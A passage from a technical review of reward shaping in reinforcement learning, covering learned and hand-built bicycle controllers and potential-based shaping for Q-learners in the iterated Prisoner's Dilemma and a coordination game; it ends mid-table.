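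A small change to the original circles would be enough to produce such a route. Suppose the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres but, once in every lap, goes straight for 21 metres when it faces the goal. Each lap is then 147 metres long and ends 21 metres closer, so the bicycle arrives after about 48 laps and 7 kilometres. Without a discount, a reward that counts retreat as negative gives this route the same total as the direct one, 1,000k, because both begin and end at the same distances from the goal. Only the discount favours the direct route, and from one moment to the next it does so by the same 2% as before. A penalty for each second on the road would give the slow route a lower total than the direct one, but the extra half hour would have little effect on a learner with γ = 0.99, and the penalty would also make an early fall less bad by comparison.

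## Later bicycle controllers and what the reward contributed

The learners that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 needed thousands of rides and still reached the goal by a roundabout route. Later researchers tried other learning methods on the same bicycle task. Their results suggest that the main problem was the 1998 learning method, which made poor use of the reward, rather than the reward itself.

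### About fifty falls

Martin gave his learner a cost at every moment of the ride:

cost = θ² + 10φ²

θ is the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, and φ is the lean angle, both in radians. Arriving earned no separate reward, so this cost defined the whole task.

The learner builds a model of the bicycle while it rides. It tracks five quantities: the lean, the handlebar angle, the rates at which these two change, and θ. The model predicts each quantity's rate of change as a weighted sum of all five quantities and the two actions, which are the torque on the handlebars and the rider's sideways shift. The policy sets each action to a weighted sum of the five quantities, plus a little noise for exploration.

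At each step the learner corrects the model using what the bicycle has just done. It then uses the model to predict the next 1.53 seconds under the current policy and adds up the predicted costs. It calculates how this total would change with each of the policy's ten weights and shifts the weights to lower the total.

After 40 to 60 falls, or about 200 simulated seconds, Martin's learner could ride to the goal or the time limit without falling. After one such ride, it consistently took almost the shortest route. It learned from every moment of riding because each observation improved a model that applied to all states, whereas a fall mainly corrected the 1998 learner's Q-values for the last few tenths of a second before it.

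A learner that looks 1.53 seconds ahead could never learn from a reward 357 seconds away, but it can learn from the heading penalty θ², which shrinks as soon as the bicycle begins to turn the right way. This penalty also changes quickly when the bicycle faces directly away from the goal and most needs to turn. Turning by 12 degrees from there lowers θ² by 13% of its maximum, whereas a reward proportional to cos θ rises by only 1% of its range. The penalty for leaning rarely outweighs the benefit of turning. Over 1.53 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to tip into the turn, riding on a circle with a radius of 20 metres lowers the total penalty whenever the heading is off by more than about 8 degrees.

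Martin's learner had no incentive to fall on purpose to stop accumulating costs, because it always summed predicted costs over the full 1.53 seconds and its linear model did not include crashes.

### Policies drawn at random

Martin also tested how hard the task is for a linear policy by drawing policies at random. He scaled the inputs and actions to between about −1 and 1, drew each weight between −2 and 2, and tested each policy on 30 rides. He tried 100,000 policies that received the acceleration of the lean as a sixth input, as the earlier learners had, and 100,000 that did not.

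| Result | With lean acceleration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in all 30 rides | 549 | 300 |
| Rode stably, but not to the goal | About 890 | About 240 |
| Median distance ridden by policies that reached the goal | 1,009 m | 1,008 m |

About one random policy in 180 reaches the goal reliably with the extra input, and one in 330 without it. Trying each new policy for a single ride would take a few hundred rides on average to find a reliable one, and most of those rides would end in an early fall. The earlier learners took 4,200 episodes to reach the goal for the first time.

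This search needs no shaping. Its only reward is a sparse one, for reaching the goal, and it scores each ride as a whole, so the discount that shrank the goal reward to 10⁻¹⁵⁶ does not apply. The delay was an obstacle in 1998 because those learners passed value back one step at a time.

The counts also suggest that balancing is the hard part. Of the policies that stayed up, 38% with the extra input and 56% without it also reached the goal, roughly as expected if a stable policy needed little more than the right sign on its response to θ to get there. More than half of the successful policies rode within 1% of the shortest distance, so the bicycle itself does not force a rider to circle.

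However, the comparison makes random guessing look more effective than it is, because Martin had already chosen policies with only 10 or 12 weights, a smooth response and θ as a direct input. If each draw had filled a table with a separate action for every state, random policies would almost never have kept the bicycle up. Martin's choice of policy form contains as much prior knowledge as many shaping rewards do.

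### Why a search may still need shaping

In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) had already searched for a policy's weights on this task. A simulator normally draws new random numbers for each ride, so the better of two policies may score worse because its rides had larger disturbances. Ng and Jordan avoid this by drawing a set of random sequences in advance and reusing it for every policy. The average return over these rides then depends only on the weights, and a standard optimizer can improve them a little at a time.

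An optimizer that improves a policy through small changes to its weights needs those changes to affect the score. If the only reward is at the goal, every policy that misses the goal scores zero, and a small change to its weights usually leaves the score at zero. Random search can still work because it tries widely different policies. For the bicycle, Ng and Jordan added shaping rewards for progress towards the goal. For other tasks with a sharp boundary around the goal, they suggest blurring the boundary at first and gradually restoring it, so that the optimizer finishes on the original reward.

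According to Martin, PEGASUS and his own method both find policies within 1% of the best, but PEGASUS needs much more riding. Ng and Jordan's policy had 15 weights, and measuring the effect of each took 30 rides, so adjusting all the weights once took 450 rides. If the first policy leaves the handlebars alone and falls after 1.74 seconds, those rides last about 780 seconds in total, whereas Martin's learner can ride stably after about 200 seconds.

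Learners that estimate values can also learn quickly. *Feature Selection Using Regularization in Approximate Linear Programs for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) describes one that trained on batches of short rides with random actions, each at most 35 states long, and sampled every action in each state. With 500 rides, or at most 17,500 states, a high share of its 100 runs produced a policy that reached the goal. LSPI, an older batch method, needed 1,500 rides to succeed in more than 80% of runs. Both methods fit their estimates to all the collected data at once, whereas the 1998 learners updated theirs one step at a time.

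### Three criteria and two neurons

A bad reward can still cause problems when the learner is better. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, tried several criteria on a simulated riderless bicycle, and each produced a different odd behaviour.

At every step, his controller used the simulator to compare pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right and leaving them alone. For each action, it simulated the ride until the bicycle crashed, assuming nobody touched the handlebars again. It then chose the action whose simulated ride did best by the criterion.

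| Criterion | What the bicycle did |
|---|---|
| Staying upright | Slowed almost to a stop and balanced by doing stunts, such as spinning its handlebars in full circles |
| Speed | Swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly made it faster |
| Riding in a straight line | Rode straight and fell over right away |

The stunts came from a flaw in the criterion. Cook wanted the bicycle to ride somewhere, but the criterion was staying upright, which a stationary bicycle can do as well as a moving one.

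The quick fall is at least partly the controller's fault. A rider must sometimes leave the straight line briefly to stay up and ride straight for longer afterwards. Cook's controller could not estimate that benefit properly, because every future it simulated ended with an unsteered bicycle falling over. In reinforcement learning terms, it performed one step of policy improvement on a policy of never steering. A full learner would repeat the step, each time assuming that the rider will go on to steer as well as it has learned to so far. If it were rewarded for every straight metre, it would have an incentive to make the correction.

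Cook thought about combining the criteria with different weights. He expected the designer to spend so long finding weights that worked that the learner's own speed would hardly matter. He turned instead to people, who tried to steer the simulated bicycle from a keyboard. None of them learned to ride in a precise direction, but they reported that they concentrated on controlling the lean. Cook turned their description into two equations:

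φ* = σ( c₁(ψ* − ψ) )

τ = c₂(φ* − φ) − c₃φ̇

The first neuron calculates a desired lean φ* from the difference between the bicycle's heading ψ and the desired heading ψ*. The function σ caps this lean so that a large error in heading doesn't tip the bicycle over. The second neuron sets the torque τ on the handlebars, based on the difference between the actual lean φ and the desired lean, and on how fast the actual lean is changing (φ̇). To turn right, for example, the controller first turns the handlebars left, which moves the wheels out from under the bicycle and makes it lean right.

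Someone has to choose the three constants for each bicycle, but Cook found that their exact values matter little. The controller could follow waypoints accurately, but it did not damp the wobbles that arise at low speed or in sharp turns. It used no reward and did not learn. As long as the lean stays below the cap, the torque is a weighted sum of the heading error, the lean and the lean's rate of change. Martin drew policies of this kind at random, which helps explain why so many of them worked.

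### Making the bicycle easier to ride

In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) proposed making the task itself easier at first, as training wheels do for a child, and then restoring the original physics.

Suppose a trainer cuts gravity to a quarter of its normal strength. A bicycle that starts to tip then takes twice as long to fall, so a beginner has twice as long to correct each mistake. But the lean needed to ride in a circle with a radius of 20 metres rises from 2.3 to 9.1 degrees. If the trainer restored full gravity all at once, a learner that kept leaning by 9.1 degrees would ride in a circle with a radius of 5 metres. Restoring gravity in small stages gives the learner time to adjust.

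The learning times Martin takes from this paper are totals, and they don't show how much time training with easier physics saves over ordinary training.

### Following a path

In *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model*, Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026) combined staged training with deep reinforcement learning and a more realistic bicycle. The bicycle was the Whipple model, which is standard in research on bicycle dynamics. It has a tilted steering axis and steadies itself only at speeds between 4.3 and 6 metres per second. The learner chose a steering angle 20 times a second but could not change the bicycle's speed. It received the bicycle's state and the sideways distances to five points on the path, four of them ahead.

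The reward for each step was

r = w(1 − d/3.5) + (1 − w)(1 − |φ|/45)

where d is the distance from the path in metres, φ is the lean in degrees, and w is the weight on following the path. The researchers restarted the ride if the bicycle strayed more than 3.5 metres from the path or leaned by more than 45 degrees.

With w = 1, the reward has no term for balance. Staying upright still benefits the learner, because a fall ends its reward for following the path. All five training runs with this reward completed the four stages of training, in fewer than 2 million steps on average. With w = 0.5, where half of the reward was for staying upright, only two of five runs completed them within 4 million steps.

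A bicycle has to lean to turn, and leaning lowers the reward. The formula for a steady turn gives a lean of 32 degrees on a curve with a radius of 8 metres at 7 metres per second. With w = 0.5, this lowers the reward by 0.36 points per step, the same penalty as for riding 2.5 metres away from the path. On the gentler curves of the first stage, at 4 metres per second, the penalty for leaning is only as large as that for riding half a metre off the path. This is consistent with the unsuccessful runs getting stuck in the second and third stages.

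| Stage | Speed | Radius of curves | Sideways shift in a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m/s | 14 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 2–7 m/s | 12–14 m | 2–4 m |
| 3 | 2–7 m/s | 10–14 m | 2–6 m |
| 4 | 2–7 m/s | 8–14 m | 2–8 m |

A learner moved to the next stage once it had completed ten test rides, each averaging at most 0.2 metres from the path. Because the bicycle's stability depends on its speed, the second stage changes the physics as well as the route. Every setting compared used the stages, so the experiments don't show how much the stages helped.

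The learner's observations mattered more than the exact formula for d. Replacing the linear formula with a bell-shaped one had no significant effect. But keeping the points ahead 2 metres apart, instead of spacing them farther apart at higher speeds, made the second stage take 2.6 times as many steps. An earlier version of the study, *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), reports that no learner finished training in initial tests where every ride began in the same direction.

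The algorithm also mattered. In preliminary tests, Soft Actor-Critic did much better than PPO, which is common in robot navigation. Weyrer and colleagues also cite work from the late 2010s in which newer algorithms learned to ride the 1998 bicycle to its goal without shaping. But they seem to use "shaping" to mean dividing the task between two networks, so those algorithms may still have been rewarded for heading towards the goal.

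In simulated tests, every controller trained with w = 1 stayed up and on course at every speed on random paths like those used in training. A few of these controllers failed at 2 or 2.25 metres per second on a harder benchmark path with a full circle, a slalom and two lane changes. The best one completed the benchmark at every speed tested, with an average distance from the path of at most 9 centimetres and a maximum of 69 centimetres.

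### From simulation to a real bicycle

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CycleRL*, trained a controller in simulation and then ran it on a real bicycle weighing 25 kilograms. It receives a commanded speed v* and heading ψ*, and acts 50 times a second. The reward at each step is

r = 1 + 3 exp(−0.25|v − v*|) + 5 exp(−0.1|ψ − ψ*|) − ‖a‖ − 2‖a − a′‖

The constant 1 rewards staying upright, and the next two terms reward the right speed and heading. The last two penalize large actions and abrupt changes in action, where a is the current action, a′ is the previous one, and the double bars denote magnitude. A lean of more than 45 degrees ends the episode.

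Liu and colleagues removed each term in turn and trained again:

| Reward | Stayed balanced | Heading error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.90% | 1.15° | 0.18 m/s |
| No reward for staying upright | 99.99% | 1.72° | 0.19 m/s |
| No speed reward | 96.71% | 1.15° | 0.59 m/s |
| No heading reward | 99.87% | 6.30° | 0.21 m/s |
| No penalty for large actions | 99.99% | 1.72° | 0.38 m/s |
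| No penalty for abrupt changes | 99.87% | 2.29° | 0.55 m/s |

The learners did not need the reward for staying upright, for much the same reason as in the path-following experiments. A perfect rider earns up to 9 points per step with it and up to 8 without it, and a fall forfeits all future points either way. Every version in the table kept at least two of the three positive terms, so every learner still had a strong incentive to stay up. Removing all three might have produced very different results.

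The heading and speed rewards mainly improved the quantities they measured. They are better seen as part of the task than as hints, since a bicycle that did not follow its commanded heading and speed would be useless however well it balanced. The penalties are closer to shaping. The penalty for abrupt changes halved the heading error and cut the speed error by two thirds, although its formula includes neither error.

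During training, Liu and colleagues also varied the bicycle's mass, centre of gravity, tyre friction, terrain, starting position and commands. This exposes the learner to a wide range of conditions, in the hope that the real ones fall within it, whereas Randløv's method starts with an easy bicycle. Without any variation, the simulated bicycle still balanced in 99.99% of rides, but its heading error rose from 1.15 to 5.16 degrees, nearly as much as it did without the heading reward. Varying only the commands reduced the error to 1.72 degrees, so most of the gain in accuracy on this test came from practice with changing commands. Variation in mass and friction may matter more for a real bicycle, but the researchers did not test its effect separately on one.

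The policy transferred to the real bicycle without retraining, but with some loss of performance:

| Measure | Simulation | Real bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed balanced | 99.9% | 95% |
| Heading error | 1.15° | 2.04° |
| Largest lean it could recover from | 27.8° | 20.1° |
| Lowest speed it could sustain | 1.05 m/s | 1.33 m/s |

It also rode on gravel, rough grass and ramps. Neither of the two conventional controllers that Liu and colleagues prepared for comparison could stabilize the real bicycle. The paper gives these controllers' success rates in simulation as 31% and 13% in the text but 76.5% and 93.2% in one table, so it is unclear how far the learned policy outperformed them there.

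### Rewards for stunts

Distance to a goal is a poor measure of progress in some stunts, because a backflip may end close to where it began and a three-point turn requires the bicycle to back away from its destination. In *LineRides*, Rho, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) therefore have the designer draw a line through space for the bicycle to follow and specify its orientation at a few points. They measure progress by the distance travelled along the line, so backing up counts as progress where the line requires it, and the designer doesn't have to decide how fast the stunt should go. The line may be physically impossible to follow exactly, so the bicycle can deviate from it within a margin. A policy trained this way could switch between normal driving and five stunts on command, including a backflip and a drifting turn.

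*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same custom robot's repertoire to front flips, wheelies, bunny hops and jumps across several tables, both in simulation and on the physical machine. Its policies learn different tasks for different stunts, such as reaching a pose, following waypoints or imitating a given motion. A separate program switches between policies when the bicycle reaches a suitable state. Randløv and Alstrøm had likewise divided their much simpler task between two networks.

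## The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: a shaped learner that leads and follows

A simulated bicycle obeys the same physics however long a learner practises on it. In a game, the other player may be learning too, so a policy that works now may stop working once the other player has adjusted to it. The standard game for studying this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) dates to 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each then receives one of four payoffs, for example:

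| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation to defect and P the punishment for mutual defection. Other numbers also work if T > R > P > S. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who always cooperate.

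A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Yet both players would be better off if they both cooperated, since each would get 3 instead of 1.

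### Tit-for-tat and Pavlov

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 faces an opponent that always plays tit-for-tat:

| Learner's policy | Payoffs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 |
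| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14 |

If the discount factor γ is high enough, the learner should cooperate, since no other policy does better. Constant cooperation beats constant defection if γ is above 1/2, but it beats alternating between the two only if γ is above 2/3.

Two tit-for-tat players cope badly with mistakes. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns to defect until another accident breaks the pattern.

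Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, recovers faster. A Pavlov player repeats a move that earned T or R and otherwise switches. With one round of memory, this means cooperating if both players made the same move last time and defecting if they made different moves. After an accidental defection, the player who slipped has earned T and defects again, while the other has earned S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so they return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

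### Why two independent learners often fail

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play against tit-for-tat and against each other. Every learner found the best policy against tit-for-tat but had difficulty with other learners. Sandholm and Crites attributed this difficulty to the other learner, which kept changing and had no built-in knowledge of the game, such as a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Learners did best if they remembered more rounds, kept their Q-values in a table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

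A learner's reward for cooperating depends on its opponent, whose policy is also changing. Early in training, both learners move more or less at random. Against a random opponent, cooperation earns 1.5 per round on average and defection earns 3, and no move affects what the opponent does next. Both learners therefore learn to defect. Once they do, a learner that cooperates alone earns 0 instead of 1. Each learner's Q-values are now correct for the opponent it faces, and cooperation would emerge only if both changed at about the same time.

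Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, found the same contrast with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They ran 100 games of 30,000 rounds for each pairing and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. Pairs of Q-learners averaged between 1.16 and 1.20 per round, close to the average of about 1.15 they would get if they always defected except when exploring at random. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.947 against a learner that remembered its own last move, but only 1.383 against a learner with no memory, which could not connect its defections with the retaliation that followed.

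These learners failed with each other partly because of their design. Even those with memory remembered only their own last move, so they could not learn to punish an opponent for defecting. But *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard to reach through self-interested learning, even for players that remember both players' last moves. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learners tended towards a non-cooperative outcome.

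Littman and Stone call a Q-learner a follower because it looks for the best response to its opponent as if the opponent would never change. Tit-for-tat is a leader because it makes cooperation a follower's best response. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) reports the same influence in a population of players. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours came to prefer defection in every state, while those with two or more came to prefer cooperation in every state.

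By contrast, a fixed leader such as tit-for-tat earns 3 per round forever against an opponent that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) tried to build one learner that could both lead and follow. They describe their experiments as preliminary.

### From an equilibrium to a potential

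Babes and colleagues started with an ordinary Q-learner whose state was the pair of moves in the previous round. The four states, written with the learner's move first, are CC, CD, DC and DD. The researchers set the temptation at 4 and kept the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0.

A policy that picks a definite move in each of four states can take 2⁴ = 16 forms. Babes and colleagues tested whether each one, paired with a copy of itself, formed a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because each player's move must be the best available in every state, including states the players would reach only by mistake. Q-learners explore all four states and learn the best move in each, so the stricter test suits them.

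Tit-for-tat fails the test. Suppose a player has just cooperated while its tit-for-tat opponent defected. Tit-for-tat calls for the player to defect next. But the opponent will now cooperate, so with γ = 0.9 continuing to cooperate is worth 30, whereas defecting is worth at most 4 + 0.9 × 27 = 28.3.

Three policies pass: constant defection, grim and Pavlov. Grim cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, so one mistake ends cooperation until both players cooperate by mistake in the same round. If each player makes the wrong move 5% of the time, two grim players both cooperate in only one round in 40. Pavlov earns by far the most of the three. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2021) later gave a general method for finding such equilibria and the conditions under which they exist.

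The potential of a state is its value when both players use Pavlov. Leaving out exploration, the calculation is short. After matching moves, both players cooperate from then on:

Φ(CC) = Φ(DD) = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

After differing moves, both defect once and then cooperate:

Φ(CD) = Φ(DC) = 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28

Babes and colleagues used the potential to set the starting Q-values, which is equivalent to adding shaping rewards during training. Both actions in a state start with the same Q-value, so the learner doesn't begin with a preference for cooperating. The differences in starting values between states guide it instead. The table gives the reward for each move against an opponent that plays Pavlov, if the learner had started with Q-values of zero and received the shaping reward directly.

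| Previous moves | Learner's move | Base reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Cooperate | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Matching | Defect | 4 | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| Differing | Defect | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Differing | Cooperate | 0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

As in the corridor with a perfect potential, every correct move earns a total reward of zero and every mistake immediately earns a negative one. Defecting against a cooperator earns a base reward of 4, but it leads to a state with a lower potential, which outweighs the extra point over cooperating.

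### When Pavlov is stable

The method needs an equilibrium to work from, and Pavlov is one only for some payoffs. After matching moves, a player can defect against its Pavlov opponent and earn T. Both then defect and earn P, after which they cooperate again. If the player had not defected, it would have earned R in both of those rounds. From the third round on, the two paths are the same, so defecting does not pay if

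T + γP ≤ R(1 + γ)

When the players' last moves differ, the opponent defects next, and defecting is the better reply for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The inequality is therefore the only condition.

With Babes and colleagues' payoffs, the condition becomes 4 + γ ≤ 3 + 3γ, which holds if γ is at least 0.5. With the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it becomes 5 + γ ≤ 3 + 3γ, which fails for every γ below 1. Raising the temptation payoff from 4 to 5 therefore removes the equilibrium on which the potential is based. Babes and colleagues acknowledge that a temptation payoff of 5 requires a longer memory (two rounds) and leave that case to future work.

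### Scores for leading and following

Babes and colleagues tested four players against two opponents. One opponent was a plain Q-learner, which a good leader should get to cooperate, earning an average payoff close to 3. The other always cooperated, and a good follower should exploit it for close to 4. The learners under test had a learning rate α of 0.01, and the opposing learner had 0.02. All the learners used γ = 0.9 and made a random move 10% of the time. Each pair played 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds, and the scores cover the last 5,000 rounds of each run.

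| Player tested | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against constant cooperation: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Plain Q-learner | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |

Both Q-learners followed well. The shaped learner's initial Q-values favoured cooperating with a cooperator, but it unlearned this through exploration. Defecting led to a state with a starting value of 28, and the learner could earn more than that there against an opponent that never retaliated. Once its estimate for the state rose above about 28.9, defecting after mutual cooperation was worth more than 4 + 0.9 × 28.9, or 30, and so more than cooperating.

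The results for leading are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Babes and colleagues write that the shaped learner leads its opponent to cooperate consistently, with an average around 3 at all percentiles. But a quarter of the shaped learner's runs ended at 2.253 or less. The median is almost the same with and without shaping, so two plain learners usually cooperated in this version of the game. Shaping mainly improved the bad runs, raising the 25th percentile from 1.507 to 2.253. With 1,000 runs, a gain of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

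Shaping also lowered the 75th percentile, from 2.923 to 2.811, probably because of how Pavlov responds to mistakes. A learner that exploits constant cooperation earns 4 when it defects and 3 when it cooperates by mistake, so an average of 3.965 means it made the wrong move in 3.5% of rounds. An exploration rate of 10% should give 5%, because half of all random moves are the preferred one, and Babes and colleagues do not explain the difference. With a 3.5% error rate, two Pavlov players would average about 2.80, because each mistake leads to a round of mutual defection. Two players that went on cooperating after a mistake would average 2.93. The better runs of the shaped learner therefore look like Pavlov playing Pavlov, while the best runs of the plain learners are close to 2.93.

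Tit-for-tat was still a much better leader, with nearly the same score in every run. The shaped learner can give in and stop punishing, which tit-for-tat never does. Babes and colleagues report that if the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped learner adapts first and becomes a follower, and the advantage of shaping disappears. They consider this an unavoidable drawback of trying to lead and follow at the same time. In the published test, the opponent's learning rate was twice the shaped learner's, which favoured leading.

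### An opponent that always defects

Babes and colleagues did not test their learner against constant defection, but its starting values indicate how it would respond. A plain Q-learner adapts almost immediately, because its Q-values start at zero and its first defection raises one of them above zero, while cooperating earns nothing. In Littman and Stone's experiments, a player that always defected earned only about 1.2 per round against plain learners, because they defected back.

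The shaped learner would take much longer. After mutual defection, both of its Q-values start at 30, although the true value of facing a constant defector is only 10. If it defects, its new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and with α = 0.01 this lowers the Q-value for defecting to 29.98. Cooperating, still at 30, now has the higher Q-value, so the learner tries it. It earns nothing, and its new estimate of 0.9 × 28 = 25.2 lowers the Q-value for cooperating to 29.952. Defecting now has the higher Q-value again, and the learner keeps switching between the two moves as both Q-values fall.

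Each update lowers a Q-value by only a few hundredths, and by less as the value approaches its true level, so the process would take several thousand rounds. For much of that time the learner would cooperate often, losing 1 point each time and giving its opponent 4 points instead of 1. It would still end up defecting except when exploring. A fixed Pavlov player would keep alternating between cooperation and defection, averaging 0.5 points per round.

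By this estimate, the learner would have settled well before the 35,000th round. The published scoring method counts only the last 5,000 of the 40,000 rounds, so it would show no loss. In a short game against a stubborn opponent, the same potential could lower the learner's score substantially.

### How much the designer must know

To calculate the potential, the designer must know all four payoffs and γ, and must find an equilibrium that is good for both players. This takes little work for a game with 16 simple policies, and Babes and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for larger repeated games. But the designer does much of the coordinating in advance by choosing Pavlov over constant defection, which is also an equilibrium, and two plain learners can fail to make that choice.

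The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the equilibrium. The plain learners started at zero, below the true value of every state. The shaped learner started at 30 for states with matching moves and 28 for the others. A learner that started at 29 everywhere would have been a useful control, because it would have had high starting values without favouring any state. It would at first have estimated defecting after mutual cooperation at 30.1 and cooperating at 29.1, so the difference of 2 between the states does affect early learning. High starting values may still account for part of the improvement, because they encourage exploration.

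*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) shows that high starting Q-values can be enough to produce cooperation in a simpler setting. Both players share one Q-table and start by always defecting. With the payoffs used by Babes and colleagues, mutual defection is worth 10. Suppose the Q-value for cooperating after mutual defection (DD) starts at 15. As the players keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls towards 10, and when it drops below 15, both switch to cooperation at the same time. They still defect after mutual cooperation (CC), so they then alternate between the two outcomes. Starting with defection after CC, this alternation is worth 19.5. If the Q-value for cooperating after CC started at 25, the estimate for defecting there eventually falls below it. The players then cooperate after both CC and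 DD, which is the Pavlov strategy.

A designer can choose such starting values from the payoffs and γ without first finding the equilibrium, although Pavlov must still be stable. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore a little, if the learning rate is small. However, the players share a table and so always change their policy together, which removes the difficulty of learning against a moving target. The proof does not cover Babes and colleagues' learners, which had separate tables and different learning rates.

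Cooperation may also not last once learners reach it. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied learners that have separate tables and never stop exploring. Random fluctuations in the Q-values eventually push such learners out of any equilibrium, most easily in the state where the two actions are closest in value. For Pavlov with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the smallest gap between action values is 0.8, with 30 for cooperating after matching moves and 29.2 for defecting. For constant defection the gap is 1, between 10 and 9. By this measure defection is more stable than Pavlov, and with these payoffs that is true for every γ below 1.

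In simulations of 200 million rounds, comparing the gaps predicted well whether learners spent most of their time defecting. When learning and exploration were fast enough, the starting Q-values made almost no difference to the final shares of time, even if both players started with the exact values for Pavlov. Potential-based shaping therefore could not produce lasting cooperation in those conditions. Babes and colleagues used much lower learning rates and far shorter games, so their learners may have stayed near their starting point for the whole experiment. Their results are evidence that the potential helps learners reach cooperation within 40,000 rounds, but not that the cooperation lasts.

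A learner can also work out for itself how its moves affect the other player's incentives. In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a small navigation task. Two players cross a grid through gates, and trying to use the most convenient gate counts as defecting. Their learner estimated each action's payoff and its "social utility", which was higher if the action made cooperation more profitable for the other player or defection less profitable. It then chose the most profitable action among those whose social utility was not negative.

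Pairs of ordinary best-response learners settled on mutual defection after 170 to 261 rounds. The new learner brought two of them to mutual cooperation, but this took 731 and 965 rounds. It did not need an equilibrium in advance, but Crandall and Goodrich note that a designer must still base the social utility on some knowledge of the other players.

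## Several learners at once: preserved equilibria and altered payoffs

Babes and colleagues gave a potential to one of two learners in 2008, before anyone had proved what a potential does to a game. Researchers also use the word "shaping" for rewards that give a player a stake in the other player's payoff. Such rewards can turn the game into a different one, while a potential preserves the game's equilibria and can only influence which of them the learners reach.

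### Why the equilibria survive

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. The test for an equilibrium looks at one player at a time and holds the others' policies fixed:

U(own policy, others' policies) ≥ U(any alternative, others' policies)

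Here U is the player's expected return. When the other players' policies are fixed, they are part of the environment, so the player faces a single-agent task and the single-agent theorem applies. Shaping subtracts Φ(start) from both sides of the inequality, so it holds after shaping exactly when it held before. The argument applies to each player separately, so it doesn't matter how many players have potentials or whether those potentials agree.

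With several learners, shaping a learner's reward with a potential is still equivalent to adding that potential to its starting Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko show this by repeating Wiewiora's induction, extending the record of each step to include every player's action and reward. The learner therefore has the same effect on the other players under either method.

The theorem implies that no potential can make cooperation an equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, or make Pavlov an equilibrium in the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

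### Which equilibrium the learners reach

A bad potential only slows a single Q-learner down. But several learners may settle in any of a game's equilibria, and a potential can affect which one they reach by influencing their early moves.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a coordination game based on one by Boutilier. The first player's opening move takes both players either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a risky state, where each picks one of two actions. The reward there is 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action.

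The reward for matching is only slightly higher than for playing safe, so the first player needs to be very sure of its partner. If the actions match with probability q, the risky branch has an expected reward of 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, which exceeds 9 only if q is above 0.95. Learners that still make random moves will struggle to match that often.

The good potential was 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. The bad potential had the 15 after a mismatch instead. A third group of learners received bonuses that did not come from a potential: 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch. The table shows the total reward for each outcome, with no discount and a potential of zero after the last step. It leaves out a further bonus of 5 for the start state, which is the same for every outcome.

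| Outcome | Base reward | With good potential | With bad potential | With plain bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
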